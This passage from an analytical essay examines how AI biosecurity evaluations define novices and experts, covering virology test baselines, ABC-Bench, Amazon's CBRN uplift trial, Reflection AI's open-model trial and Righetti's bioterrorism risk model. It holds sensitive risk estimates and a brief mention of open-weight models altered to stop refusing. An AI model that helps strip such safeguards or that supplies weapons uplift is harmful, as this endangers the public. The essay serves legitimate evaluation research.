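Zhang and colleagues do not describe the training of the experts who took the human pathogen and molecular biology tests. This omission matters because the experts were outscored on one of these tests and had the higher score on the other. Our molecular biologist would be an expert on the molecular biology test and an intermediate on the other two. If the experts on all three tests had a background like hers, the results in the table would reflect how well each test fitted their training more than how much models help novices.

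Expert averages also vary widely between tests. Hendrycks and Hiscott list 60% for a test of the knowledge behind weapons of mass destruction, 79% for one on laboratory protocols and 38% for a harder test of the same kind. A model that scores 50% would be far below expert level on the first protocol test and well above it on the harder one. Hendrycks and Hiscott also warn that some companies have begun to set their thresholds for concern so high that virologists would fall below them. For example, a company that worried only about scores above o3's 43.8% would treat almost every virologist on SecureBio's panel as too unskilled to be dangerous.

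### Biologists who had to write code

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used a different kind of expert. The Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark tests whether AI agents (models that can use software tools to carry out a task) can do computer work in molecular biology. The human experts needed a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also needed at least one year of experience in molecular biology or cloning and at least two years of Python programming. Liu and colleagues checked their CVs, paid them $200 for each task they finished and allowed up to five hours per task.

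This minimum requires more education than SecureBio's minimum for virologists, and much more specific technical skills. Most virologists would not meet it, because they don't program. Our molecular biologist would count as an expert in this study if she had learned Python, even if she had never grown a virus.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 for designing pieces of DNA, 0.22 for a design problem with no published method and 0.20 for programming a laboratory robot. Between nine and 13 people did each task. All eight models that Liu and colleagues tested beat the median expert on every task for which the models' scores could be counted. (Several models refused some tasks.)

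The experts' scores were sharply split, which these averages don't show. Liu and colleagues also report the share of experts each model beat. On the first task, a model that averaged 0.75 beat 58% of the 12 experts, or seven people. A model that averaged 0.76 beat 92%, or 11 people, and so did a model with a perfect score. Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75, and one must have scored 1. Those five scores add up to about 4.0. The 12 experts averaged 0.33, which also gives a total of about 4.0, so the other seven must have scored zero or very close to it.

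The median expert on this task therefore scored about zero, so a model could beat the median by getting almost anything right. The five people who scored above zero averaged about 0.8, and four of the eight models scored lower. A group in which more than half of the members score zero is a poor standard for "expert level", whatever degrees they hold, although it would be circular to define experts as the people who did well on the task.

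Liu and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores. Some experts made mistakes in biology and others in programming. The graders corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation, but not faulty logic. An expert would normally do the first task with a dedicated design tool or by hand, but the test required code. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that models outperformed the experts most consistently in coding. Some of them were probably experts in the biology but intermediates in programming.

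Liu and colleagues write that there is "no consensus on who exactly constitutes an 'expert'", and they expect other groups of experts to get different results. They recommend letting experts use their usual tools, even if the AI agents use different ones. The baseline would then better measure what trained people can do, but the comparison with the models would be less exact.

Zhang and colleagues gave tasks from the same benchmark to some of their 47 programmers. On the DNA design task, those without a model averaged 0.17 and those with one averaged 0.78, more than twice the doctoral biologists' average. But these novices had been chosen partly because they could program, so they may have been better than many of the experts at programming, which was half of what the task required. On the problem with no published method, novices scored zero with or without a model, while the experts averaged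 0.22. If the two studies scored the tasks in the same way, biological training still gave the experts an advantage on that problem. The advantage may not have lasted, since Liu and colleagues found that a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, averaged 0.78 on it by itself.

### One specialist or several

SecureBio argues that good experts can score low on the virology test because no individual expert covers a whole field. The correct answer to each question is one on which several virologists agreed, and single virologists were worse than expected at finding it. SecureBio thinks that models do better because their training data contain the combined knowledge of many specialists. It compares this to the way a researcher with a failed experiment ordinarily shows the results to several colleagues who have worked with the technique.

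The formula for the marking gives a rough idea of how much colleagues could help. Suppose that three virologists each judge 78% of statements correctly and settle every statement by majority vote. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 88% of the time:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 ≈ 0.88

On a question with six statements, the trio would then score about 45%, twice one virologist's score. That is slightly above o3's score and well above the 27.7% scored by novices with models. Real colleagues share training and misconceptions, so they would gain less, but half the calculated gain would still put the trio ahead of the novices.

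SecureBio's reply explains the low scores, but it also limits how they can be used, because the baseline represents a lone virologist who can't ask anyone for help. That baseline is reasonable for a single trained attacker but too low for a laboratory or a well-resourced team, whose members can correct one another. A company that wants to know whether a model adds anything to such a team would need to test a panel of specialists working together.

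When agreement among experts sets the answer key, a person or model that answers correctly loses marks wherever the experts are wrong, and this becomes a bigger problem as models improve. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and has begun to ask how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Amazon instead used its specialists as a panel of graders, but graders can also misjudge an answer that is better than their own.

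### Written scores and bench skill

A high score on these tests doesn't establish someone's tier of laboratory skill. In Hong's laboratory trial, only about 5% of the novices with models from the same period completed the core sequence. Many of those novices were biology students, who would probably have done at least as well on the written tests as people with degrees in English. Such a novice could therefore outscore a virologist on paper and still fail to produce a virus in eight weeks. A virologist who scores 22% can run experiments that the novice can't.

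SecureBio's test doesn't measure physical skill. SecureBio designed it to capture tacit knowledge, but written questions can capture only the weak kind. Zhang and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit technical knowledge in general, though they say that nobody yet knows how their results carry over to a laboratory. In its summary of the research, Scale Labs says that years of study can sometimes be "approximated in hours with an LLM", but that people would still have to turn the knowledge into action.

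The test also leaves out some of the work. Each virology question comes with a list of possible answers and a description of the problem by someone who understood it. A novice at the bench has to notice that something is wrong and work out which details matter before asking for help. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but replies that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where the test's questions arise. That may be true for determined people, but many participants in Hong's trial had all of these and got stuck much earlier.

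Novices may also not keep their improved scores once they stop using the model. One novice who used a model on the human pathogen test reported finding answers more than learning the principles behind them. If this was typical, the novices would fall back towards their old scores without the model, whereas a virologist would keep what she knows. Skill tiers exclude help from AI, so a novice who scores 28% with a model still counts as a novice.

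The objection is weaker where a machine does the physical work. In a check on the robot task, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write the instructions for a real laboratory robot, while a human assistant supplied photographs and passed on error messages. All three attempts joined the DNA correctly. However, the assistant used a standard commercial kit in an equipped laboratory, and joining the DNA was only one step of a much longer process. SecureBio itself says that the benchmark covers a small part of what an attacker would need and doesn't show that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop.

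Hendrycks and Hiscott draw a much bolder conclusion from the virology test. They estimate that a few hundred people come from the top virology programmes, and argue that the risk of a deliberate release grows by orders of magnitude if models give the same skills to hundreds of millions. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped to develop the test.) Their argument equates a good score with a virologist's skill. The laboratory evidence suggests that this is wrong for most people, but the risk could still grow if it were right for a small share of them. If one in 10,000 out of 300 million users could turn a model's advice into competent laboratory work, that would be 30,000 people, far more than the few hundred specialists. Written tests don't measure whether the real share is one in 10,000 or one in ten million, because nobody who takes them has to do the laboratory work.

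## A trial with a floor and a ceiling for each weapon type

Most human trials have set either a minimum or a maximum for their novices' training, but not both. Hong's laboratory trial capped bench experience, while OpenAI's required students to have taken at least one biology course. Amazon's trial, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, sets both, with separate limits for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Amazon ran it with Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that also audits the company's models for CBRN risk.

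### Who could take part

To qualify for the biology part, a person needed to have completed at least one college course in a relevant subject, but not a degree in the field. Participants could therefore range from a first-year student who had just passed introductory biology to a final-year student about to graduate. The chemical and radiological parts also excluded people with no technical education in the relevant sciences and people whose expertise was above the ceiling.

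The nuclear part had a ceiling on expertise but no floor. Gupta and colleagues explain that an introductory nuclear physics course teaches little about weapons, and that the main danger is theft and smuggling of material, which no ordinary degree covers. Taking the course therefore hardly makes someone better prepared. A literature student could count as a novice in the nuclear part but be too unskilled for the biology part.

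Amazon and Nemesys recruited through professors, university mailing lists and social media. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered and filled in a survey about their degrees, courses and experience with language models. Staff then checked each registrant by hand and assigned those who qualified to a weapon type that matched their knowledge. The trial ended with 527 usable participants. This screening was more careful than that of Zhang and colleagues, who relied on people's own descriptions of their backgrounds for their written tests.

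### What the participants did

Each participant wrote a plan for a fictional attack, and nobody carried out any part of a plan. One group wrote plans in a six-hour session using the internet. A second group had the model from the start. A third wrote plans using the internet, then revised them with the model in a later four-hour session.

This design gives two measures of uplift. Generative uplift is the difference between plans written from scratch with and without the model. Revisionist uplift is the improvement in a person's own plan after the second session. Everyone who returned for the second session had the model, so revisionist uplift also includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours of work without it.

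Sixty-seven specialists graded the plans without knowing which ones came from people with the model. The organisers removed remarks that would have revealed its use. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in terrorism or security scored each plan, and another joined if the scores differed too much. Graders were instructed not to penalise short notes if the necessary steps were there. This reduces a problem OpenAI had noticed in its own trial, where longer answers scored as more complete.

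Gupta and colleagues count a gain as material if it is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and is at least 10% of the scale's range, which is one point on the 11-point scales. The gain must also appear in both the generative and the revisionist comparison, so extra working time alone can't produce a positive result.

| Weapon type | Participants | Material uplift | Assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Reliability standard met |
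|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 137 | no | 69% | in part |
| Biological | 139 | no | 19% | no |
| Radiological | 120 | yes | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | 135 | no | 26% | no |

(The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, four more than its total of 527.)

The last column reflects the concern in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. Gupta and colleagues asked the graders how likely the assisted plans were to succeed and compared the answers with the record of past plots or thefts of each kind, so the standard differs between weapon types. For delivering the weapon, the standard was 26% in biology and 7% for radiological weapons. The radiological plans averaged 23%, which is above their own standard but slightly below the biological one.

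Gupta and colleagues conclude that uplift depends on the weapon type. That is probably true, but each part of the trial had its own eligibility rule, so the participants also differed between weapon types. The trial can't show how much of the difference between the radiological and biological results is due to differences between the participants.

Amazon had already reported the same pattern in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a study with Nemesys that had nearly 800 participants and found meaningful uplift only for radiological weapons. This may well be the same trial, counted before the organisers discarded unusable plans, but neither paper links the two. Both papers report that Amazon responded by adding safeguards. Gupta and colleagues add that the altered model no longer exceeded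 the thresholds when they tested it again.

### How much "no material uplift" rules out

The biology groups had about 47 people each, nearly twice as many as the groups in OpenAI's trial. Suppose that plans vary with a standard deviation of two points on the 11-point scale. By the formula used for OpenAI's trial, the smallest gain that two groups of 47 can reliably detect at a threshold of 0.05 is

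(1.64 + 0.84) × 2 × √(2/47) ≈ 1.0 point

which matches the minimum that Gupta and colleagues call material. But the Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter. With ten comparisons it would be 0.005, which is also the level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for new claims about cause and effect. The smallest detectable gain would then be about 1.4 points, and the trial would miss a true gain of one point more than half the time.

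The biology result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit to people between the floor and the ceiling, but weaker evidence against a modest one. The extra session strengthens this evidence slightly, because more working time should have made any benefit easier to detect.

### The biology graduate is too skilled

Anthropic's policy gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background, so the person it describes can naturally be read as including a biology graduate. Amazon's trial excluded biology graduates from its biology part because they had finished their degrees.

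The two groups overlap. A physics graduate who once took a biology course fits Anthropic's example and could also have joined Amazon's trial, if the ceiling applies only to degrees in the field. But even if both companies had tested the same model, Anthropic couldn't use Amazon's biology result to argue that the model hadn't crossed Anthropic's threshold, because the sample didn't include the kind of person the threshold most obviously covers.

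*Principles and Guidelines* recommends that a trial state which population its findings cover, and treats a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model. By that standard, Amazon's explicit rule is a strength, because it shows that the biology graduate is missing, which a vaguer label would have left unclear.

### Do skilled participants inflate the effect?

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for the ceiling. The first is that people with medium or high skill can already plan or carry out an attack, so including them would mix their existing ability with the model's help, "inflating the measured effect".

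This mostly doesn't hold for a trial with a control group, though it would for one that looked only at plans written with the model. If the organisers assign people at random, graduates end up in both groups and raise both averages, so subtracting one average from the other cancels out their existing skill. The revisionist comparison removes it even more directly, because it compares each person with herself.

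Suppose that students who have taken one biology course score 3 points without the model and 5 with it, while graduates score 6 without it and 7 with it. In a trial of students alone, the average gain is 2 points. In a trial with equal numbers of students and graduates, the average score rises from 4.5 without the model to 6 with it, a gain of only 1.5. The graduates lower the average gain because they have less to learn from the model or less room to improve. If they had instead gone from 6 to 9, the average gain would have risen to 2.5, because they would have gained more than the students.

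Chance can put more graduates in one group than in the other. Suppose a trial has two groups of 45 people, ten of the 90 are graduates, and without any help each graduate would score 3 points more than a student. If seven of the graduates land in the group with the model, this creates a false gain of about 0.27 points (3 × 4/45). The imbalance is just as likely to favour the other group, so it adds noise without inflating the effect on average.

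A graduate would probably have had almost as much room to improve as the participants in this trial. Technical graders gave the biology plans that people wrote or revised with the model an average chance of about 7% of delivering the weapon, so even a much better plan would have scored far below the top of the scale. A graduate might also have made better use of the model's advice, as Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about prior skill implies. Only testing graduates would show whether including them would have raised or lowered the measured gain.

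The worry about inflation is much more justified for the trial's other criteria, which have no control group. One is whether at least 10% of the sampled assisted work contains expert-level instruction. If a fifth of the participants were specialists, and half of them would have produced work of that standard unaided, their work alone would reach 10% even if the model contributed nothing. The reliability standard has the same weakness, because it uses the graders' estimates for assisted plans without subtracting what people could have done on their own.

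There is also a good statistical argument for a narrow tier, based on Romero-Severson and colleagues' point about varied groups and sample size. If students' and graduates' scores each have a standard deviation of 2 points and their averages are 3 points apart, an equal mixture has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Detecting a gain of the same size would then take about 56% more people, or roughly 70 in each group instead of 45. This is a reason to test graduates separately or in a larger trial, but not to treat their results as misleading.

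Gupta and colleagues also give a policy reason. Most safety frameworks are meant to determine whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, and experts already could. This is a better argument for experts than for the biology graduate, because it assumes that she already knows enough to be dangerous. Ouagrham-Gormley's account of accomplished civilian virologists who needed about five years to learn weapons work suggests that she does not. If the model could supply what she lacks, she would be one of the newly enabled people that the frameworks are meant to cover.

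### Could people below the floor act on the advice?

Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no relevant education because such people could not carry out a model's instructions. They argue that even with a very capable model, a person without that education would face obstacles at every stage.

This may be true, but the trial's participants only had to write plans, not act on them, and people without a science course can also write plans. Scale Labs and its partners recruited people with humanities backgrounds for Zhang and colleagues' written tests. Many of them would probably have fallen below Amazon's floor, yet their group's scores on the tests improved.

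Amazon's reason for the floor also applies to many people above it when the task is laboratory work. Few of the novices Hong and colleagues tested completed the core laboratory tasks, although about half were studying biological sciences. If plausible attackers are defined by their ability to act on advice, one introductory course is a weak test of that ability. A few months of laboratory work would be a better test, but requiring it would make recruitment harder and bring the tier closer to what other studies call intermediate.

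The floor also excludes people who never studied science, whom Microsoft's low-skilled tier seems to include. Amazon's biology result gives Microsoft little information about them. There are also far more of them than biology students. If there were fifty times as many people below the floor as in the trial's tier, and each were fifty times less likely to succeed, the two groups would pose the same total risk.

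### Near experts who could serve as experts

The trial did not test a large group of people whose qualifications fall between the ceiling for participants and the level required of graders. A biology graduate, for example, was too qualified to take part and, unless she had expertise in weapons, not qualified enough to grade. Our molecular biologist could have been a technical grader, because a doctorate in a relevant field was one of several ways to qualify, and the trial preferred but did not require a specialty close to the weapon concerned. Someone at an advanced stage of a doctorate could also have qualified.

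The scale for judging the model's instruction uses a different threshold for expertise. Its four levels are far short of expert, near expert, expert-level and beyond expert-level, and it defines "near expert" as equivalent to a doctoral student or teaching assistant. A doctoral student a few months from finishing might therefore qualify as an expert grader but have to rate an explanation that matched her own knowledge as only near expert.

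This inconsistency did not change the outcome, since every weapon type passed the 10% mark for expert-level instruction. It would matter in a closer case. Suppose 8% of ratings were expert-level or higher and another 6% matched what an advanced doctoral student could produce. The model would fall short of the mark under the rating scale but pass it, with 14%, under the rule for choosing graders.

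### Reflection AI's twenty novices

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller trial, from November 2026, that used nearly the opposite rule. The report accompanies the company's first open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter. The participants were educated to undergraduate level or below, in fields outside science and technology. Most such people would fall below Amazon's floor for biology unless they had taken a relevant course. This trial would also have excluded the biology graduate, because she had studied a science.

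Ten people used Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan and could consult only their assigned model. Nemesys Insights helped build the marking scheme, which had 14 weighted pass-or-fail items. Those items made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far through the sequence of stages the plan would have succeeded. One specialist marked the plans, whereas at least four marked each plan in Amazon's trial.

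| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi average falls to about 1.1. If one novice in ten could do as well with either model, about 35% of ten-person Beam groups would include no such person. The difference in averages, which Reflection AI acknowledges is not statistically significant, is therefore very weak evidence that Beam is safer.

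The company nevertheless concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices. The trial can't support this conclusion because no participants worked with only the internet. The score of 56 might be a sign of substantial uplift for a few novices if everyone would have scored zero without a model, but it might mean almost nothing if some would have scored 50. One success in ten is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. A median of zero describes the typical participant, but it doesn't rule out that a model helps an unusually able one.

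Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3 to find out whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from open models that people can already download. That is a reasonable question for the company, but it differs from Amazon's, which was about help beyond what public tools provide. If each new open model gave novices 10% more help than the one before, each comparison would show only a small increase, but after five releases novices would be getting about 61% more help than at the start.

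The comparison may also have reflected differences in the models' refusals more than differences in their knowledge. On a written test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and Kimi K3 scored 60%. On a separate test of requests that models should refuse, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If refusals lowered the scores of novices who used Beam, those scores are weak evidence of what the novices could do with a copy of the model altered to stop refusing.

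## A risk model with three education groups

A trial can measure how much a model helps people in one skill tier, but not how many such people there are or how many of them would ever attempt an attack. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated both to turn trial results into a yearly risk. GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, published the report. The report covers only attacks in which one to five people, without orders from a state or terrorist organisation, make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. This definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, because more than five people worked on its weapons.

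Righetti sorts possible attackers into people with doctorates in wet-lab biology, people with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else.

### Counting the groups

For each group, Righetti took the number of Americans who join it each year and multiplied it by three other estimates.

| | Wet-lab biology doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members a year in the United States | 2,600 | 435,000 | 4 million |
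| Equivalent number of year groups | 16 | 25 | 40 |
| Share who could afford the equipment | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Multiplier for the whole world | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Product | 87,000 | 23 million | 192 million |
| Righetti's final estimate | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |

A working life spans about 45 year groups, but Righetti counts far fewer for people with degrees, because fewer people took these degrees in the past and older graduates may have lost their skills or never learned current techniques. He raised the figure for doctorates after comparing it with private estimates. The final numbers are rough, with 90% ranges of 40,000 to 400,000 for doctorates, 10 to 40 million for STEM graduates and 100 to 400 million for the others.

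Righetti also leaves out people who could not get the $10,000 to $100,000 he thinks an attacker would need for equipment, such as a virologist with no savings and no way to raise money.

Each group contains people with very different skills. A biology graduate is in the same group as a software engineer. An experienced laboratory technician without a science degree is one of the "others", although she might do better in the lab than most of the graduates. The top group covers fields such as biochemistry, microbiology and immunology, and includes our molecular biologist. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who has testified to Congress about this danger, used a stricter standard and counted at least 500 new American experts a year. Righetti counts five or six times as many, and allows for this by assuming that a smaller share would succeed.

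He acknowledges that he could have divided people by wealth or by "agenticness", which roughly means drive and initiative. He chose education because the literature on expertise discusses it at length and because data on it exist. Governments publish the number of science degrees every year, but nobody publishes comparable figures on drive. These are good practical reasons for the choice, but they don't show that education predicts success better than drive does.

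### When the categories blur

Righetti's treatment of effort suggests that drive matters a great deal. He assumes that about half of the people still trying give up each time the length of the effort doubles. Of those who try for at least a month, about 32% last three months, 16% six months, 8% a year and 4% two years.

The analysis stops at two years because the education groups become hard to tell apart after that. Righetti notes in a footnote that a STEM graduate who spends more than two years learning wet-lab biology could just get a doctorate. A doctorate usually takes longer, but the groups' skills can already overlap by then. After two years at the bench, this graduate might be more capable than someone who finished a doctorate in 1995 and went into management. The model would still count her as a graduate because it sorts people by their education at the start.

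Persistence also makes a large difference within the two years. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of making the virus with three months of effort, 3.5% with six months and 7% with a year. By Righetti's assumption, 16% of those who start would stop between three and six months, 8% would stop between six months and a year, and 8% would carry on for longer. If nobody succeeds in under three months, the group's overall success rate is roughly

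0.16 × 0.8% + 0.08 × 3.5% + 0.08 × 7% ≈ 1.0%

The most persistent 8% therefore account for more than half of the successes (63% in Righetti's own calculation). So a 1% success rate for STEM graduates is an average across many people with almost no chance of success and a few with a real chance.

### The six factors

The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths a year = people × laboratory success × operational success × intent × escalation × deaths per epidemic

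Laboratory success is the chance that someone could make a known virus in a working laboratory if they didn't have to avoid the police. Operational success is the chance that someone who could do this would also succeed in the real world, where they would have to get materials, set up a laboratory and avoid detection. Intent is the share of people who would try in a given year. Escalation is the chance that a released virus kills at least 10,000 people.

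| Factor, without AI help | Doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Intent, per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The laboratory success rates are Righetti's judgements. The experts he interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside her specialty, while others thought most novices could succeed with online resources and courses. His written sources disagreed too. The survey by Williams and colleagues implied about 11% for people with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates. An earlier panel of 12 experts had given highly skilled individuals a 55–75% chance and novices 0–5%. A rough check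 against error rates in unrelated work, such as surgery, suggested 13% and 0.02%. Righetti settled on 20% and 1%, with 90% ranges of 5–50% and 0.1–4%.

The rates with AI help have even less empirical support. In Righetti's main scenario, they rise from 20% to 40% for people with doctorates, from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates and from 0.1% to 1% for everyone else. The increase for graduates is an assumption of the scenario, in which a hypothetical randomised trial has found that a model enables 10 percentage points more STEM graduates to make a virus within three months. Righetti then doubles the rate for people with doctorates, reasoning that a model that helped graduates this much would probably help them too, though by a smaller factor. Hong's laboratory trial found no such gain on its core sequence.

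Applying such a trial's result to real attackers requires another judgement. Righetti adds the trial's 10 points directly to the graduates' overall success rate, but that rate includes people who give up early. He estimates that only about a third of those who put in a month would last three months. If everyone in the trial stayed to the end, and the model did not improve the chances of people who quit sooner, a 10-point gain in the trial would mean a gain of about 3.2 points among all who start. Attackers who kept going for a year might gain more than 10 points, which would bring the overall gain somewhat closer to 10.

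### Who is helped most?

Multiplying each group's size by its success rates gives the number of people who could make the virus in a laboratory, before accounting for operational obstacles.

| | Doctorates | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Success rate with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2 | 11 | 10 |
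| Capable people without AI | 30,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Capable people with AI | 60,000 | 2.2 million | 2.0 million |
| Added capable people | 30,000 | 2.0 million | 1.8 million |

People with doctorates gain the most in percentage points, twice as much as STEM graduates and over 20 times as much as the third group. STEM graduates have the largest relative gain and the largest increase in the number of capable people. The table could therefore support either the claim that AI mainly helps experts or the claim that it mainly helps people without doctorates, depending on the measure used.

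The change in percentage points shows how much a model would improve one doctorate-holder's chances. The headcount is more useful to an agency worried about how many people could do the work. The ratio shows how quickly a group's capability is growing, but it can be large even when the group started with almost none. If a group of 1,000 people went from a 0.1% success rate to 1%, the tenfold rise would add only nine capable people.

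Plausible changes to Righetti's estimates would erase the graduates' lead over the others. He gives the others a success rate of 0.1% in his scenario tables but 0.05% in the section where he estimates it. With the lower figure, their rate rises 20-fold, the largest increase of any group. They would also add more capable people than the graduates if there were about 222 million of them instead of 200 million, which is well within his range. The small number of capable people added among those with doctorates is much less sensitive to his estimates. Even if there were 400,000 people with doctorates, the top of the range, AI would make only 80,000 more of them capable.

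### Moving a boundary

The 10-point gain among STEM graduates is a warning threshold. If a trial reached it and there was also evidence that the AI model can help people plan an attack, the world would be in Righetti's main scenario. But whether a trial reaches the threshold depends on who takes part.

Righetti's list of possible attackers includes "non-expert individuals", none of whom has more than an undergraduate degree. This category combines the STEM graduates with most of the others, so a trial of novices could easily recruit half of its participants from each group. By the risk model's figures, 0.55% of such a sample would succeed without AI and 6% with it, a gain of about 5.5 points. The researchers would report that the AI model fell well short of the 10-point alarm, even though the graduates in their sample gained exactly 10 points. The graduates would have to gain about 19 points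 for the whole sample to gain 10.

The ratio is almost the same in the mixed sample (10.9) as for graduates alone (11) because both groups improve by roughly the same factor. An alarm set at a tenfold rise would have gone off in either trial, but it would also go off for a model that raised a success rate from one in a million to one in 100,000.

In a sample that matched the real population, with ten "others" for every STEM graduate, the average gain would be only 1.7 points, even further below the 10-point threshold. Across 220 million people, that would still mean 3.8 million more people could make the virus. A 10-point threshold therefore makes sense only for the group for which Righetti chose it.

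Mixed samples also need more participants. Detecting the graduates' rise from 1% to 11% takes about 66 people in each arm, according to the formula used for Hong's trial, which is only approximate at such low rates. The half-and-half sample needs about 128 per arm, and the sample that matches the population needs about 420.

Admitting people with more training to the trial causes the opposite error. Suppose that a model raised the graduates' success rate by only 8.9 points, and that one participant in ten had a doctorate and gained 20 points. The average gain would be 10 points, which would set off the alarm even though the graduates gained less than that.

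The top group's average could hide a similar split. Suppose that a sixth of the doctorate-holders, roughly the share who might meet Esvelt's stricter standard, have a 70% chance of success without AI, and that the rest, including our molecular biologist, have a 10% chance. The average is 20%, as in Righetti's model. If AI didn't help the specialists, the others' chance would have to rise from 10% to 34% to bring the average to 40%. The molecular biologist's chance would more than triple, though the model would show only a doubling for people with doctorates.

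### A success rate with the wrong label

The operational factor is needed to get from capable people to actual risk, but Righetti's report describes it inconsistently. It is described as a success rate in its definition and in the section that estimates it, but the summary tables label the same row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", which is the opposite.

The label is almost certainly a mistake. Righetti says he gives people with doctorates a higher figure because they seem better able to overcome operational obstacles. If 65% were the share who are stopped, people with doctorates would be stopped two and a half times as often as people with no science degree.

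The model's output also suggests that the figures are success rates. If they are, the first three factors multiply to about 124,000 capable people without AI and 1.1 million with it. If they are rates of being stopped, the totals are about 307,000 and 3.1 million. Righetti reports 89,000 and 981,000, much closer to the first pair. The remaining difference is probably because he reports the midpoints of many simulated runs, which need not equal the product of the central values.

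For people without doctorates, the tables give a rate of 26% in some places and 33% in others, while the text gives 50%. At 50%, nearly twice as many graduates would count as capable as at 26%.

The rate also stays the same with AI, although the scenario assumes that AI helps with operations as well as laboratory work. A panel of judges would have to give AI-assisted plans an average of 7 out of 9, about twice what RAND's internet-only teams scored. Righetti reasons that people who can make a virus unaided are unusually able, so they would probably cope with the other obstacles too. People who succeeded in the laboratory only with a model's help would be less exceptional. He assumes that the model's operational help roughly makes up for this difference. This is plausible, but he has no data showing that the two effects are the same size.

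### From capable people to attacks

Intent changes the ranking of the groups again. Righetti assumes that someone with a doctorate is ten times as likely to attempt an attack as a STEM graduate, partly because people with doctorates know more about the possibility and are more likely to succeed. Multiplying the first four factors gives each group's expected number of successful attackers a year. Without AI, people with doctorates account for about 74% of expected successful attackers, although they are fewer than one in 1,000 of the people in the model. With AI, their share falls to about 21% and the STEM graduates' share rises from 20% to 61%.

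Graduates account for about 68% of the risk that AI adds, people with doctorates for 12% and everyone else for 20%. By that measure, the model supports concern about people with a science degree but no specialist training, which is roughly how Anthropic describes its less skilled attacker.

These shares depend heavily on the figures for intent, which are among the weakest in the model. Righetti's 90% range for people with doctorates runs from 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. If they were no more likely to attempt an attack than STEM graduates, they would account for about 22% of the risk without AI, instead of 74%. Several of his reviewers thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to terrorism, while others argued that they were more likely.

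Righetti also doubles the intent of STEM graduates and the others in the AI scenario, because people may be more willing to try something that has become easier. A trial that measures skill can't detect this change. In his simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their intent to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Making both changes raises expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

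### The headline and the reviewers

Righetti's central estimate is that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attacker from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to about 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000), assuming that nobody adds new safeguards.

The same uncertain factors affect both estimates, so the overlap between their ranges doesn't mean that the increase could easily be zero. If intent were ten times lower than Righetti thinks in every group, both probabilities would fall about tenfold, and the risk with AI would still be about seven times the risk without it. The sevenfold increase depends much more on the assumed laboratory rates.

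Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their combined median rose from 0.1% a year to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%), and expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). The six experts' median estimate of how many people AI would make capable was 350,000, lower than Righetti's 981,000. The reviewers had read a draft with his reasoning before answering, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be.

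GovAI's summary page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the rise as 0.1% to 0.6% and attributes this estimate to Righetti, but in the full report these are the reviewers' figures. Someone who read only the summary would think his estimate was little more than half its actual size.

Disagreement about intent may explain part of the gap. Three reviewers were reluctant to increase it in the AI scenario, and one called this too speculative. If intent stays the same and Righetti's other figures are unchanged, multiplying the central values gives a risk of about 0.7% a year, close to the reviewers' median.

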